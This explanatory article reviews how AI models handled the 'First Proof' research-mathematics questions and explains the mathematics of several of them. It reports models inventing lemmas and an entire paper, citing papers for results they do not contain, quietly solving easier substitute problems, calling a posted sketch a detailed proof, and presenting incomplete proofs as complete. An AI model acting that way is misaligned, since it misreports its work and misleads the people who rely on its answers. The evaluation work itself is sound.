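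The 2024 paper could still have helped a great deal. Kileel describes question 9 as a fourth-order variant of one of its theorems and says that a model that found and understood the paper would have a "warm-start". The prompt that produced the successful answer discouraged web search, but the paper could have been in the model's training data. The model's argument differs from Kileel's proof for question 9, which makes simple copying less likely. Kileel does not compare the argument with the 2024 proof, so it is unclear how much the model relied on that paper.

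Blumberg concluded that the models solved the problems closest to ones already solved in the literature. Of the two they solved, question 9 was close to a theorem in the same field by the same people, and question 10 was close to a computational technique from another field.

### Question 5: the right statement without a full proof

Question 5 is from equivariant homotopy theory, which studies shapes and related objects together with their symmetries. The basic objects here are G-spectra. A G-spectrum is something like a space that keeps only the features that survive when its dimension is repeatedly raised, with a finite group G of symmetries acting on it. The slice filtration sorts G-spectra into levels, roughly as dimension sorts ordinary shapes.

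The standard theory includes operations called transfers, which pass information from a smaller group of symmetries to a larger one. Blumberg asked about settings where only some transfers are available. The models had to define a suitable slice filtration for these settings, then state and prove a test for an object's level. The test had to use the object's geometric fixed points. These are simpler objects, one for each subgroup of G, and each roughly captures what its subgroup leaves unmoved.

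Blumberg chose the question because it was a natural but nontrivial generalization of a published result. Hill and Yarnall had proved a test of this kind in the standard setting. The proof by Blumberg, Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson and the models' attempts all follow the basic outline of Hill and Yarnall's paper.

The best answers from both Gemini and ChatGPT had an essentially correct definition and test. Blumberg told Columbia News that the models had "guessed" the formula. A good guess was possible because the new test resembles the old one. The proof has to show that the resemblance holds when some of the transfers are missing, and the models were weakest there.

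ChatGPT's answer was presented as valid in the new setting but covered what that requires only briefly, so some of its later statements lacked necessary hypotheses. It also used a notion of "geometric objects" from Hill and Yarnall's paper without defining it. Gemini's answer had a gap in one direction of the test. In Blumberg's view, its argument that the condition on fixed points is sufficient to put an object at a given level was more of a sketch.

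An essentially correct statement did not count as a solution because the question asked for a proof, and a reader who wanted to rely on the result would still have had to write much of it. Even so, Blumberg said the models "did OK" and that he would consider such answers a good start from a graduate student.

A more lenient judge might have given the models three out of ten, because Blumberg's comments on one answer are mixed. In June, the organizers told referees to ask for minor revisions when a few errors could be readily corrected, and for major revisions when a flaw needed significant work. Of the two, only minor revisions counted as a pass. In the interview, Blumberg mentioned "various small errors," which sounds like minor revisions, but he wrote that a necessary argument was only a sketch, which sounds more like major revisions.

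### Invented lemmas and an invented paper

Many of the other answers to question 5 were much worse. Blumberg wrote that a number of runs cited nonexistent lemmas from a real paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and that one run made up an entire paper and credited the result to it. In the interview he said that "a bunch of them" had hallucinated whole papers, but his written comment is more specific and probably more accurate about the number. Some answers also made seriously false mathematical claims, for example about which spectra satisfy the tom Dieck splitting, a theorem that breaks certain fixed points into simpler pieces.

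An invented citation damages a proof more than a missing one does. The method in question 10 works whether or not anyone credits Airola and Pahikkala, and a later author can add the reference. But if a proof depends on a lemma that doesn't exist, the step that relies on it has no support. The reader also loses time looking for the source and may not be sure whether the lemma is fictitious or just hard to find.

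Williams had the same problem when she used AI tools herself. She told the Harvard Gazette that models sometimes say the answer to her question is in a paper of hers that does not exist. She recognized these references as false only because they named her as the author. Abouzaid and colleagues say that in June, referees for the second batch found a subtler error, in which answers cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. To catch this, someone has to open the cited paper and compare its theorem with what the proof needs, because checking that the paper exists is not enough.

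## Which answers avoided the question that was asked?

On questions 1, 3 and 6, the models often answered something easier than the question. On question 3, they either used a method that Williams had ruled out in the question or solved an older version of the problem. On question 1, ChatGPT presented a sketch from Hairer's homepage as a full proof. On question 6, it admitted that it had no answer and offered a partial result. This was the only outright admission of failure mentioned in the question authors' comments.

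### Question 3: finding a process to fit known probabilities

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, 6,000 people might be spread over three rooms, and at each step, each person moves or stays put with probabilities that depend only on the room they are in. If the expected number in each room stays the same while people keep moving, the proportions in the rooms form a stationary distribution. If people can get from any room to any other, there is only one such distribution, and it also gives the long-run share of time that each person spends in each room.

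Williams specified the stationary distribution and asked for rules for moving that produce it, whereas mathematicians usually start with the rules and work out the distribution.

A standard recipe, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, does this for any target. Suppose rooms A, B and C should hold people in the ratio 1:2:3. At each tick, everyone picks one of the other two rooms at random. A person who picks a room with a larger weight moves there. A person who picks a room with a smaller weight moves with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, and otherwise stays. The chances are then:

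| Current room | Move to A | Move to B | Move to C | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weight 1) | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B (weight 2) | 1/4 | – | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C (weight 3) | 1/6 | 1/3 | – | 1/2 |

Room A starts with 1,000 people, room B with 2,000 and room C with 3,000. On average, 500 people move each way between A and B, 500 between A and C, and 1,000 between B and C. The number of people in each room therefore stays the same, as required.

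The recipe works equally well for any other positive weights, so it shows only that some chain exists for every target and provides no information about the particular target in question 3. It also takes the weights as input. Williams had anticipated this and asked for a "nontrivial" chain, meaning one whose transition probabilities are not described using the polynomials that define the target.

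### The chain that Williams wanted

The states in question 3 are the arrangements of labelled particles on a ring of n sites, where label 0 means an empty site. Each state has a polynomial, called an interpolation ASEP polynomial, in the variables t and x₁, …, xₙ, with one xᵢ for each site. These polynomials add up to the interpolation Macdonald polynomial, and the target probability of each state is its polynomial divided by that sum.

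The answer to the question is yes. Ben Dali and Williams (2026), in *A probabilistic interpretation for interpolation Macdonald polynomials*, construct a suitable chain, the interpolation t-Push TASEP. (TASEP stands for "totally asymmetric simple exclusion process", a model of particles that hop in one direction around a ring or along a line, with at most one on each site.) Each move has three stages:

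1. A bell rings at a randomly chosen site j, with chances that depend on t and the x's.
2. The particle at j sets off clockwise. Whenever it passes a particle with a smaller label, or an empty site, it stops there with probability 1 − t. A particle that loses its place sets off in the same way, until one of them lands on an empty site.
3. Site j is now empty. The vacancy, treated as a particle with label 0, starts again from site 1 and travels towards j. At each site on the way it may take the place of the particle there, which then travels on towards j under similar rules.

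The smallest case has two sites and one particle. With t = 1/2, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, the formulas give each site a probability of 1/2 for the bell, and the vacancy in the third stage displaces a particle at site 1 with probability 1/3.

If the particle is at site 1, it moves to site 2 whenever the bell rings at site 1. When the bell rings at site 2, the second stage does nothing, but the third moves the particle to site 2 with probability 1/3. The total chance of leaving site 1 is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the particle is at site 2, it leaves only if the bell rings there and it isn't sent straight back, so its chance of leaving is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of leaving site 1 is twice the chance of leaving site 2, so the particle spends a third of its time at site 1 and two thirds at site 2.

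Apart from a common factor, the two polynomials in this case are x₁ − 1/t and x₂ − 1. Their values are 2 and 4, the same 1:2 ratio. Ten sites with ten different labels have 3,628,800 arrangements, each with its own polynomial, but the three stages stay just as short. Such a chain is appealing, according to an epigraph to Ben Dali and Williams's paper, because someone who had never seen the polynomials could discover them by studying how the particles are distributed. Metropolis–Hastings cannot be used for this because running it requires already knowing the polynomials.

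### What the models offered for question 3

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the best answer to question 3 in their tests was a Metropolis–Hastings chain. It had the right stationary distribution, but the question had explicitly excluded it.

Sometimes the models gave a variant that replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, which Ben Dali and Williams had published earlier. The formula adds up the weights of diagrams called signed multiline queues. Williams treated this variant as trivial too, which seems right because an equivalent formula gives the same numbers and therefore the same chain. One could argue that the variant complied, since the question literally bars only the use of the polynomials. "Nontrivial" has no exact mathematical definition here, so a grader has to use some judgment in applying it.

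The formula could have helped the models find a proof, because the human proof uses the same diagrams, signed multiline queues, which are stacks of rows of balls. Ben Dali and Williams show that the second and third stages of a move in their chain correspond to adding two layers to the stack, one of each of its two alternating types. They use this to prove that one move of the chain leaves the target probabilities unchanged. The models that used the formula instead used it to compute the weights for a general recipe.

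The models also often solved a different problem, replacing the interpolation ASEP and Macdonald polynomials with the ordinary ones. Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already found a chain for the ordinary polynomials, the t-Push TASEP. In the usual notation the two kinds of polynomial differ only by an asterisk, so a non-specialist could easily miss the change.

The ordinary polynomials are the highest-degree terms of the interpolation polynomials. In the two-site example, x₁ − 1/t and x₂ − 1 become x₁ and x₂, with values 4 and 5. In the older chain, the particle therefore spends 4/9 of its time at site 1, but the question requires 1/3. The older chain has no third stage, and the bell rings at each site with a probability proportional to 1/x. Ben Dali and Williams show that their chain turns into the older one as the x's become very large. The models had solved this limiting case, but finding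 the missing stage was a large part of the actual problem.

Williams told the Harvard Gazette that AI sometimes shifted her query to another question that the existing literature could answer. Similarly, on question 2, some answers proved a much easier, well-known statement, and only some of those acknowledged it. This kind of substitution can be harder to catch than a mistake because every line of the proof may be correct, so the reader has to compare the theorem proved with the one in the question.

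In the New York Times interview that The Star reprinted, Williams described a different failure in one test. The model would announce a final solution, notice a catch, modify its answer and announce another final solution, in what she called an infinite loop. She did not say which model it was or when she ran the test. The model did find problems with its own work, whereas the answers discussed above solved the wrong problem without comment.

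People who could keep prompting had the opposite problem. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos report in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that models readily claimed success early and often accepted their own faulty proofs. They had one model take a proof apart and rewrite every step, then had another model audit the rewrite. This produced an AI solution to question 3, which was still under audit when they wrote. If the solution holds up, the one-shot rule partly caused the evasions in the organizers' tests, since a single follow-up pointing out the missing asterisk might have brought a model back to the question asked.

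### Question 1: what a shift does to a random field

Question 1 is whether two probability measures are equivalent. A probability measure assigns a probability to every event, and two measures are equivalent when they assign probability zero to exactly the same events.

A bell curve and the same curve shifted one unit to the right are equivalent because, although they give most events different probabilities, neither rules out anything the other allows. The distribution of a number chosen evenly between 0 and 1 is not equivalent to the same distribution shifted right by a half, because the shift makes values between 1 and 1.5 possible, and these had probability zero before.

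With infinitely many random quantities, even a bell curve can fail the test. Suppose each number in an endless sequence is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on 0, and then 1 is added to every number. The long-run average is certain to be 0 for the original sequence and 1 for the shifted one. Mathematicians call such measures mutually singular, because some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. But if the amounts added are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the shift fades quickly enough, relative to the randomness already in the sequence, for the two measures to be equivalent.

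The Φ⁴₃ measure describes a random field in a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined. The field is so rough that it has averages over regions but no values at single points. It comes from one of the few quantum field theories with interacting particles that mathematicians have constructed rigorously. The Gaussian free field describes the simpler theory without interactions. Hairer asked whether adding a smooth function ψ to the Φ⁴₃ field gives a measure equivalent to the original.

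It does not. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni prove that the original and shifted measures are mutually singular for every smooth ψ that is not zero everywhere. Like the long-run average in the example above, their proof relies on a quantity that behaves differently in the two cases:

1. Smooth the field by removing all frequencies above some cutoff N.
2. Take the cube of the smoothed field and add correction terms that cancel the parts that would otherwise blow up as N grows.
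3. Average the result against ψ and divide by (log N)^γ, where γ is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1.

For the original field, this quantity is certain to approach zero along a suitable sequence of growing cutoffs. Adding ψ to the field adds a term to the quantity, because one of the corrections is multiplied by the field and grows at least as fast as log N. After the division, this term still grows at least as fast as (log N)^(1−γ), so the quantity cannot approach zero. Convergence to zero along this sequence therefore has probability one under the original measure and zero under the shifted one.

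The growth is extremely slow. With γ = 3/4 and a cutoff of 2¹⁰⁰, the factor (log N)^(1/4) is only about 2.9, so a computer simulation would help little in guessing the answer.

A rough calculation points to the right answer. If one pretends that the field has an ordinary probability density, the ratio of the shifted density to the original contains a term that diverges, which suggests that the measures are mutually singular. Hairer and Peroni explain why this is not a proof. One of the expressions in the calculation does not define a random field. Measures can also converge when their densities do not. For example, a density that oscillates faster and faster, with ever taller peaks, can still approach the uniform distribution when averaged over small regions. A model could therefore have reached "no" by a plausible route and still have been far from answering the question.

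### A sketch cited as a proof

Before the tests, Hairer had posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that ChatGPT simply quoted this note and claimed that it contained a detailed proof. This did not answer the question, because the prompt had asked for a complete and rigorous argument.

The answer was rather good as a literature search, since a mathematician who needed the result would be glad to learn that a leading expert had already sketched a proof. But its description of the note was harmful, because a reader who trusted it would think the matter was settled in print and might build further work on it. The omission on question 10 was less serious in this respect, because that answer contained the full method and lacked only the credit.

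Howlett calls question 1 "contaminated" and adds that the models still failed to fill in the gaps. The leak did not raise their score, because the organizers required a proof and the note did not contain one. If the organizers had graded only the yes-or-no answer, ChatGPT would presumably have received credit for a fact it had looked up.

The note makes question 1 a poorer test of what the models could prove. It could have helped them by giving away the answer and an outline of the argument. It could also have hurt them, since a model that finds an apparent proof by the question's author has less reason to attempt its own. The organizers' comments are not enough to separate these effects.

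### Sound reasoning from a false premise

Other answers to question 1 reached the wrong conclusion. The models started from the claim that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field, and the rest followed:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field. (This is false.)
2. The free field is equivalent to itself shifted by a smooth function. (This is true, and standard.)
3. Shifting both measures in the first claim keeps them equivalent, so the shifted free field is equivalent to the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure.
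4. The Φ⁴₃ measure is therefore equivalent to its own shift.

Hairer confirms that the deduction follows from the premise. The premise would have been right in two dimensions, where the corresponding interacting field is equivalent to the free one, but in three dimensions the two fields are mutually singular. Barashkov and Gubinelli (2021), in *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem*, include a self-contained proof of this. Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji (2024), in *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs*, derive it from a more general theorem and point out that specialists had in effect known it since James Glimm's work of 1968. The models had therefore applied a two-dimensional fact to the three-dimensional case, an error that a search could have corrected.

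Correcting it would have removed the wrong answer without supplying the right one, because a measure can be mutually singular with the free field and still be equivalent to its own smooth shifts. Hairer and Peroni explain that, if the dimension can take fractional values in a suitable sense, equivalence with the free field breaks down at dimension 8/3, while equivalence with smooth shifts lasts until dimension 3. Question 1 is exactly on the second borderline, so the answer is hard to guess from general principles, and a fact borrowed from a neighbouring case is likely to mislead.

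### Question 6: large sets with few internal connections

A set of vertices in a graph is ε-light if, whatever numbers the vertices have, the edges inside the set account for at most a fraction ε of the sum of squared differences across all the graph's edges. A set with no internal edges is ε-light for every ε, so being ε-light is a looser condition than having no internal edges. Spielman asks whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph with n vertices has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

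Spielman's answer is yes, with c = 1/42. He builds the set one vertex at a time, keeping two quantities under control. The first measures how close the edges inside the set are to exceeding an allowance for their share of the total. The allowance starts at ε/2 and rises by 21/n with each new vertex. After εn/42 additions, it has risen by ε/2 to ε, the most the definition permits.

The second quantity measures how strongly the set is tied to the vertices outside it. If these ties became too strong, every later addition would bring in too much at once. Spielman shows that at least half of the remaining vertices keep the first quantity within bounds, and more than half keep the second within bounds. So at least one vertex does both, and the construction can always continue.

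Gemini produced a purported proof that such a constant exists. It began with some correct statements but became very vague where it had to finish the argument. This fits a pattern Hairer described in the same New York Times interview as Williams, in which models gave a lot of detail on the easy parts and very little at the crux. The referees for the second batch noticed it too. Abouzaid and colleagues report that some of the June answers justified the hardest step only by appeal to "standard arguments".

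*An Attempt at "First Proof"* (2026) describes an outside attempt in which a mathematician spent about a day passing ideas between Gemini 3 Pro and the free version of ChatGPT. Both models confidently answered yes and presented incomplete proofs as complete. ChatGPT tried to use a theorem of Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava that applies readily to random selections of edges. The difficulty seems to be that the question requires a choice of vertices, and choosing a vertex brings in all its edges to the other chosen vertices at once. When the mathematician pointed this out, ChatGPT produced new versions that hid the same problem under more definitions.

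### The one admitted failure

In the organizers' own tests, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro stated that it could not answer question 6. It instead gave a correct upper bound of 1/2 for the constant c, if c exists.

Spielman's comment does not include ChatGPT's argument, but a simple graph shows why the bound holds. The graph has 100 vertices, joined by single edges into 50 separate pairs. If S contains both ends of an edge, we can give one end the number 1 and every other vertex the number 0. The total is then 1, and all of it comes from an edge inside S. This share is larger than any ε below 1, so S is not ε-light.

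An ε-light set in this graph can therefore contain at most one vertex from each pair, or 50 in all. The guarantee requires at least 100cε vertices, so c can be at most 1/(2ε). This limit is 1 for ε = 0.5 and about 0.505 for ε = 0.99, and it approaches 1/2 as ε approaches 1. Because a single value of c has to work for every ε, c cannot be more than 1/2.

Proving this upper bound is much easier than answering Spielman's question. The bound needs only one counterexample, while the question requires a proof that covers all graphs. The bound also leaves open whether the constant exists. Together with Spielman's proof, it places the best possible constant between 1/42 and 1/2.

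ChatGPT's answer added no more to the organizers' total than Gemini's, but it was more useful to a reader. Spielman had to follow Gemini's argument until it failed and then consider whether anyone could rescue it. A reader could check ChatGPT's answer in a few minutes and see exactly what remained to be proved. The answer was openly incomplete even though the prompts asked for a complete answer and did not mention the option of giving up. This is little evidence of how often the model would acknowledge a gap, since the organizers did not repeat the query. OpenAI later tried the question on an internal model, and in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) it judged the resulting proof likely to be correct.

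Accounts of the tests have mostly overlooked this episode. Howlett wrote that the AIs could produce "confident proofs to every problem", and Hairer spoke generally of the models' "absolute confidence". Howlett's statement may be true if it means that at least one model claimed a proof for each question. It is wrong as a description of all the answers, because on question 6 Gemini claimed a proof but gave a vague argument, and the other model admitted that it had no proof.

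## Where did the attempted proofs break?

The models attempted full proofs for questions 2, 4, 7 and 8 and failed, but some attempts contained more usable work than others. An expert could close the gap in the proof for question 8 with a lot of extra computation. The best answer to question 2 was correct up to the hardest step, then tried something impossible. The plans for questions 4 and 7 could not have worked.

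### Question 8: smoothing a surface with corners

Question 8 takes place in four-dimensional space, with coordinates q₁, q₂, p₁ and p₂. A parallelogram casts one shadow on the p₁q₁ plane and another on the p₂q₂ plane. A flat face is Lagrangian if the signed areas of the two shadows add to zero for every parallelogram in it. The plane of q₁ and q₂ is Lagrangian because both shadows are line segments, while the plane of p₁ and q₁ is not. A curved surface is Lagrangian if its tangent plane is Lagrangian at every point.

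Abouzaid asks whether a surface made of finitely many flat Lagrangian faces, with exactly four faces at every corner, always has a Lagrangian smoothing. The answer is yes. A Lagrangian smoothing is a family of smooth Lagrangian surfaces that converges to the original surface. (The full definition also restricts how the surfaces in the family may move.) Rounding off edges is ordinarily easy, but here the rounded surface must stay Lagrangian everywhere.

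A single corner is fairly easy. Unless its four faces lie in one plane, a linear change of coordinates that preserves the Lagrangian condition puts it in a standard position. This position is built from two L shapes, one formed by the positive axes of the p₁q₁ plane and the other by those of the p₂q₂ plane. Pairing every point on one L with every point on the other gives a surface in four-dimensional space with four flat faces, one for each choice of an arm from each L.

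Replacing each L with a smooth curve, such as the branches of the hyperbolas p₁q₁ = ε and p₂q₂ = ε between the positive axes, smooths this corner. At every point, the new surface has one tangent direction in each of the two planes, so both shadows have zero area and the surface is Lagrangian. As ε shrinks to zero, the hyperbolas approach the L shapes.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the two best answers gave a local smoothing at every corner, using essentially the same linear algebra as the human solution. Both answers failed at joining the local smoothings into one surface. Each corner needs its own change of coordinates, so the roundings at the two ends of an edge need not match. The answers included the claim that suitable coordinates existed near each vertex and each edge, but no discussion of whether these choices were compatible.

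In its answer to the prompt that allowed web search, the model falsely claimed that one can choose disjoint neighbourhoods of the edges and the vertices. Every edge ends at a vertex, so neighbourhoods that cover the whole surface must overlap, and the choices have to agree on the overlaps. In its answer to the other prompt, the model first altered the surface near the vertices, which changed its shape near the edges. It then applied an edge move that required the original shape.

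One cannot simply blend two Lagrangian surfaces where they overlap, as a small example shows. When p₁ and p₂ are functions of q₁ and q₂, the surface is Lagrangian exactly when the rate of change of p₁ in the q₂ direction equals the rate of change of p₂ in the q₁ direction. The surfaces (p₁, p₂) = (0, 0) and (p₁, p₂) = (0, 2q₂) both meet this condition. Blending from the first to the second with a weight w that rises from 0 to 1 as q₁ increases gives (0, 2wq₂). The two rates are then 0 and 2w′q₂, where w′ is the slope of w, so the blend is not Lagrangian where w is changing and q₂ is not zero.

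The remedy is to blend the functions that define the surfaces instead. On each of these surfaces, p₁ and p₂ are the partial derivatives of a single function, which is 0 for one surface and q₂² for the other. Blending the functions gives wq₂², whose partial derivatives are (w′q₂², 2wq₂). The resulting surface is Lagrangian, but the proof has to keep the extra term w′q₂² small.

Abouzaid's solution does this for the whole surface. He first chooses a plane through every point consistently, so that he can describe nearby smooth Lagrangian surfaces by functions. The choices made at the two ends of an edge always extend along it because the space of permitted planes can shrink continuously to a single point (it is contractible). He then blends the functions using weights. In a blending strip of width about ε, the slope of the weights grows like 1/ε, but the functions differ by only about ε². The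 extra term is therefore about ε and disappears as the strip narrows.

Abouzaid thinks that the models' errors can be repaired, but only with significant computations involving changes of coordinates, which would become extremely burdensome in any generalization. He designed his own proof to avoid most of that work, so that experts could readily extend it to other spaces and higher dimensions. The models' approach was therefore workable, but their answers were far from finished. By the standard of the second batch, those answers would probably have failed because they needed major revisions.

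Experts can disagree about how much of this detail a proof needs. Feng and colleagues asked seven mathematicians to assess the preferred answer to question 8 from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent. Five accepted it and two considered it incomplete. One of those two found the proof weakest where the smoothings at the vertices have to extend along the edges, which is also where the answers in the organizers' tests failed. None of the seven reported an error. According to Feng and colleagues, the mathematicians essentially agreed about the mathematics and differed over what "publishable after minor revisions" means.

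### Question 2: one function for every representation

Nelson's question concerns representations of two groups of invertible matrices, one of size n × n and the other of size (n + 1) × (n + 1). The matrix entries come from a number system such as the 3-adic numbers, in which two numbers are close if a high power of 3 divides their difference. A representation of a group is a way for the group to act on a vector space, often a space of functions. Each representation in the question has an associated space of functions on its group, called Whittaker functions.

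The Rankin–Selberg integral combines a Whittaker function W from the larger group with a Whittaker function V from the smaller one. Number theorists use such integrals to study L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function. For this purpose, the integral must be finite and nonzero.

Nelson fixes a representation Π of the larger group and asks whether a single W can work for every representation π of the smaller group, and the answer is yes. V may depend on π, but the only adjustment to W is a shift whose size depends on the conductor of π, a measure of how complicated π is.

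In some runs, the models proved a much easier, well-known statement in which W may also depend on π. The problem requires a single W that works for every π.

The best attempt, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, respected the condition. The model identified a suitable W and, like Nelson, reduced the problem to finding a V for which

∫ V(g) ψ(−Q gₙₙ) dg ≠ 0

The integral runs over the n × n matrices g for which the entries of both g and its inverse are integers of the number system. Here gₙₙ is the bottom-right entry of g, and the conductor determines the size of Q. The function ψ sends each number to a complex number of absolute value 1 and turns addition into multiplication. Nelson calls the nonvanishing of this integral "the key point".

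The model tried to choose V so that the integrand would be constant wherever it was nonzero. This would have finished the proof, because equal nonzero contributions cannot cancel, but no such V exists even for n = 1. In that case, g is a single number and V has to be a multiple of a multiplicative character, a function f satisfying f(xy) = f(x)f(y).

Take the 3-adic numbers and the character that equals 1 on integers with remainder 1 after division by 3, and −1 on those with remainder 2. Let ω = e^(2πi/3), a cube root of 1. With a suitable choice of ψ, the exponential factor is ω for remainder 1 and ω² for remainder 2. The integral is then half of the following sum:

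1·ω + (−1)·ω² = (−1/2 + i√3/2) + (1/2 + i√3/2) = i√3

This is a Gauss sum, a classical object in number theory. The two terms have different real parts, so the integrand is not constant, but the sum is not zero. Changing V cannot help, because it can only multiply both terms by the same constant. The statement the model needed was therefore true, but its method could not prove it.

The cancellation is much stronger for larger primes. For a prime p, the corresponding sum has p − 1 terms of absolute value 1, and its total has absolute value √p. When p = 101, the 100 terms add up to a total of absolute value only about 10, and a proof has to explain why the total is never zero.

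For larger n, Nelson finds the same obstacle by considering scalar matrices, which multiply every entry by the same number. Multiplying g by a scalar matrix multiplies V(g) by a nonzero factor, so if V is nonzero at one matrix, it is nonzero at all its scalar multiples. The model had claimed that V could vanish outside a set too small to contain all these multiples. It attributed the claim to a "standard Howe-vector existence result", but Nelson says the stated condition never holds.

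In Nelson's own proof, the integrand becomes constant only after he transforms the integral. He uses a functional equation due to Godement and Jacquet, which relates an integral of this type to one involving a Fourier transform. The new integral runs over matrices whose last row is (0, …, 0, 1) up to multiples determined by the conductor. For V he takes the "newvector" of π, a standard function that equals 1 on all these matrices. The integral is therefore the volume of this set times a nonzero factor.

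A mathematician could keep the model's choice of W and its reduction, but would have to discard the last step and supply the main idea of the proof. In this respect, the answer was further from a solution than the answers to question 8, where the missing work was long but mostly computational.

### Question 4: an inequality about the roots of polynomials

Srivastava's question is about a way of combining two polynomials, p and q, that have the same degree n, leading coefficient 1 and only real roots. Each way of pairing the roots of p with the roots of q gives a polynomial whose roots are the sums of the pairs. The average of these polynomials over all possible pairings is the finite free convolution, written p ⊞ q. Its roots are also real.

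The question also uses a quantity Φ that measures how crowded the roots are. Give each root λᵢ a score, the sum of 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) over all the other roots λⱼ. Φ is the sum of the squares of the scores, so it is large when some roots are close together. Srivastava asks whether the following always holds:

1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)

The answer is yes. For n = 2, the two sides are always equal. For example, suppose p has roots ±3/2 and q has roots ±2. One pairing gives the sums ±7/2 and the other gives ±1/2, so the average polynomial is x² − 25/4, with roots ±5/2. The roots of p, q and the average polynomial are therefore 3, 4 and 5 apart. Two roots at distance d have scores 1/d and −1/d, so 1/Φ is d²/2, and the inequality becomes 25/2 ≥ 9/2 + 16/2.

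The same happens for any two quadratics. The squared gap of x² + a₁x + a₂ is a₁² − 4a₂. The convolution with x² + b₁x + b₂ has coefficients a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ + a₁b₁/2, so its squared gap is

(a₁ + b₁)² − 4(a₂ + b₂ + a₁b₁/2) = (a₁² − 4a₂) + (b₁² − 4b₂)

The squared gaps add, as in Pythagoras's theorem. *Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and p-Stam Phase Transitions* (2026) notes that equality holds for Hermite polynomials, this theory's counterpart to the bell curve. Every quadratic with two different real roots is a shifted and rescaled Hermite polynomial, so n = 2 is too special to test the inequality.

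Degree 3 is more informative. Shifting the roots changes nothing, so it is enough to consider polynomials of the form x³ + ax + b. For these,

1/Φ = −2a/9 − (3/2)(b/a)²

and the convolution just adds the two values of a and the two values of b. Take roots −3, 1 and 2 for p, and −2, −1 and 3 for q. Then 1/Φ is about 0.45 for each polynomial and about 3.11 for their convolution, so the inequality holds with plenty of room.

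The formula also gives a short proof for degree 3. The terms −2a/9 add up exactly. If all the roots are real, both values of a are negative, and the new ratio b/a is a weighted average of the two old ones, so its square cannot exceed the sum of their squares. Such formulas become much more complicated from degree 4 on. Srivastava's comments mention only one attempt at the general case, n ≥ 4, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with the prompt that discouraged web search.

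### The classical proof and the model's version of it

The model tried to imitate a proof of the classical Stam inequality. If a random variable has density f, its score is f′/f, and its Fisher information I is the average of the squared score. For independent random variables X and Y, the inequality is 1/I(X + Y) ≥ 1/I(X) + 1/I(Y). *When Finite Free Curves Split* (2026) notes that Gaussian variables give equality. For them, 1/I is the variance, and the variances of independent variables add.

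Nelson Blachman's proof of 1965 has four steps:

1. The score of X + Y at a value z is the average of X's score over all the ways in which X and Y can add up to z. The same is true with Y's score.
2. For any positive numbers a and b, (a + b) times the score of X + Y is therefore an average of a times X's score plus b times Y's score.
3. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The cross term disappears because X and Y are independent and their scores average to zero. This gives (a + b)² I(X + Y) ≤ a² I(X) + b² I(Y).
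4. Setting a = 1/I(X) and b = 1/I(Y) and rearranging gives Stam's inequality.

For polynomials, the first step is the difficult one, because there are no obvious random variables whose scores one could average. Jorge Garza Vargas, Srivastava and Zack Stier found a substitute in the Jacobian, a matrix that records how the roots of p ⊞ q move when the roots of p and q move slightly. It turns the scores of p, multiplied by a, and the scores of q, multiplied by b, into the scores of p ⊞ q, multiplied by a + b. They then prove that the Jacobian never increases the length of the vectors that matter here. This replaces Blachman's third step, and his fourth works unchanged. The full version of the work, *Finite Free Information Inequalities* (2026), uses the same connection to prove several related inequalities.

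ChatGPT tried to use random matrices to find the missing probability space. This was a sensible start, since p ⊞ q is the average characteristic polynomial of A + UBUᵀ, where A and B are matrices with the roots of p and q as eigenvalues and U is a random rotation. After three pages of standard facts, the model analyzed r = p ⊞ q far from its roots. Its attempted proof then included the claims, without details, that Φ(r) could be obtained from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots and that residue calculus would finish the proof. Srivastava writes that the sequence of steps did not make sense to him.

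The residue of a function at a point γ is the coefficient of 1/(x − γ) in its expansion there. If r has distinct roots γ₁, …, γₙ, then r′/r is the sum of the terms 1/(x − γᵢ), and its derivative is minus the sum of the terms 1/(x − γᵢ)². The derivative has no 1/(x − γᵢ) terms, so all its residues are zero. In the example with gaps 3, 4 and 5, Φ(r) is 2/25, which cannot be computed from residues that are all zero.

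Correcting that claim would not fix the proof. Srivastava points out that the model considered only the score of r, not those of p and q. Blachman's method relates all three scores to one another, so it cannot work with only one. This objection applies only to this plan, since someone might conceivably prove the inequality without using scores.

Srivastava's other objection, which applies more widely, is that the model never used the fact that the convolution preserves real roots. The inequality is false for arbitrary polynomials. For example, x³ − 3x has three real roots, but x³ + 2x + 1 has only one. Their convolution is x³ − x + 1, and the inequality fails because the formula for degree 3 gives about −1.28 on the left side and about −0.15 on the right. The two values of a have opposite signs here, a case the short proof for degree 3 had to exclude. An argument that works equally well without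 real roots would also prove this false statement, so it must contain an error.

The human proof requires real roots to show that the Jacobian does not increase length, because this step relies on a convexity theorem for polynomials whose roots remain real. The squares in the definition of Φ also matter. *Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and p-Stam Phase Transitions* reports counterexamples in every case tested with powers higher than 2. A vague appeal to residue calculus was very unlikely to capture such delicate conditions.

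### Question 7: a fixed-point lemma that is false

The symmetries of a regular tiling of the hyperbolic plane, for example, form a uniform lattice. They are a discrete group, and they carry copies of one bounded region over the whole plane. Weinberger's question is about uniform lattices in semisimple Lie groups, a large family of continuous symmetry groups that includes the motions of the hyperbolic plane.

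The fundamental group of a space describes the loops in it. The universal cover is an unwrapped version of the space in which every loop can shrink to a point. For example, the universal cover of a circle is a line, and the circle's fundamental group acts on the line by whole-number translations. In general, the fundamental group acts on the universal cover so that only the identity fixes any point.

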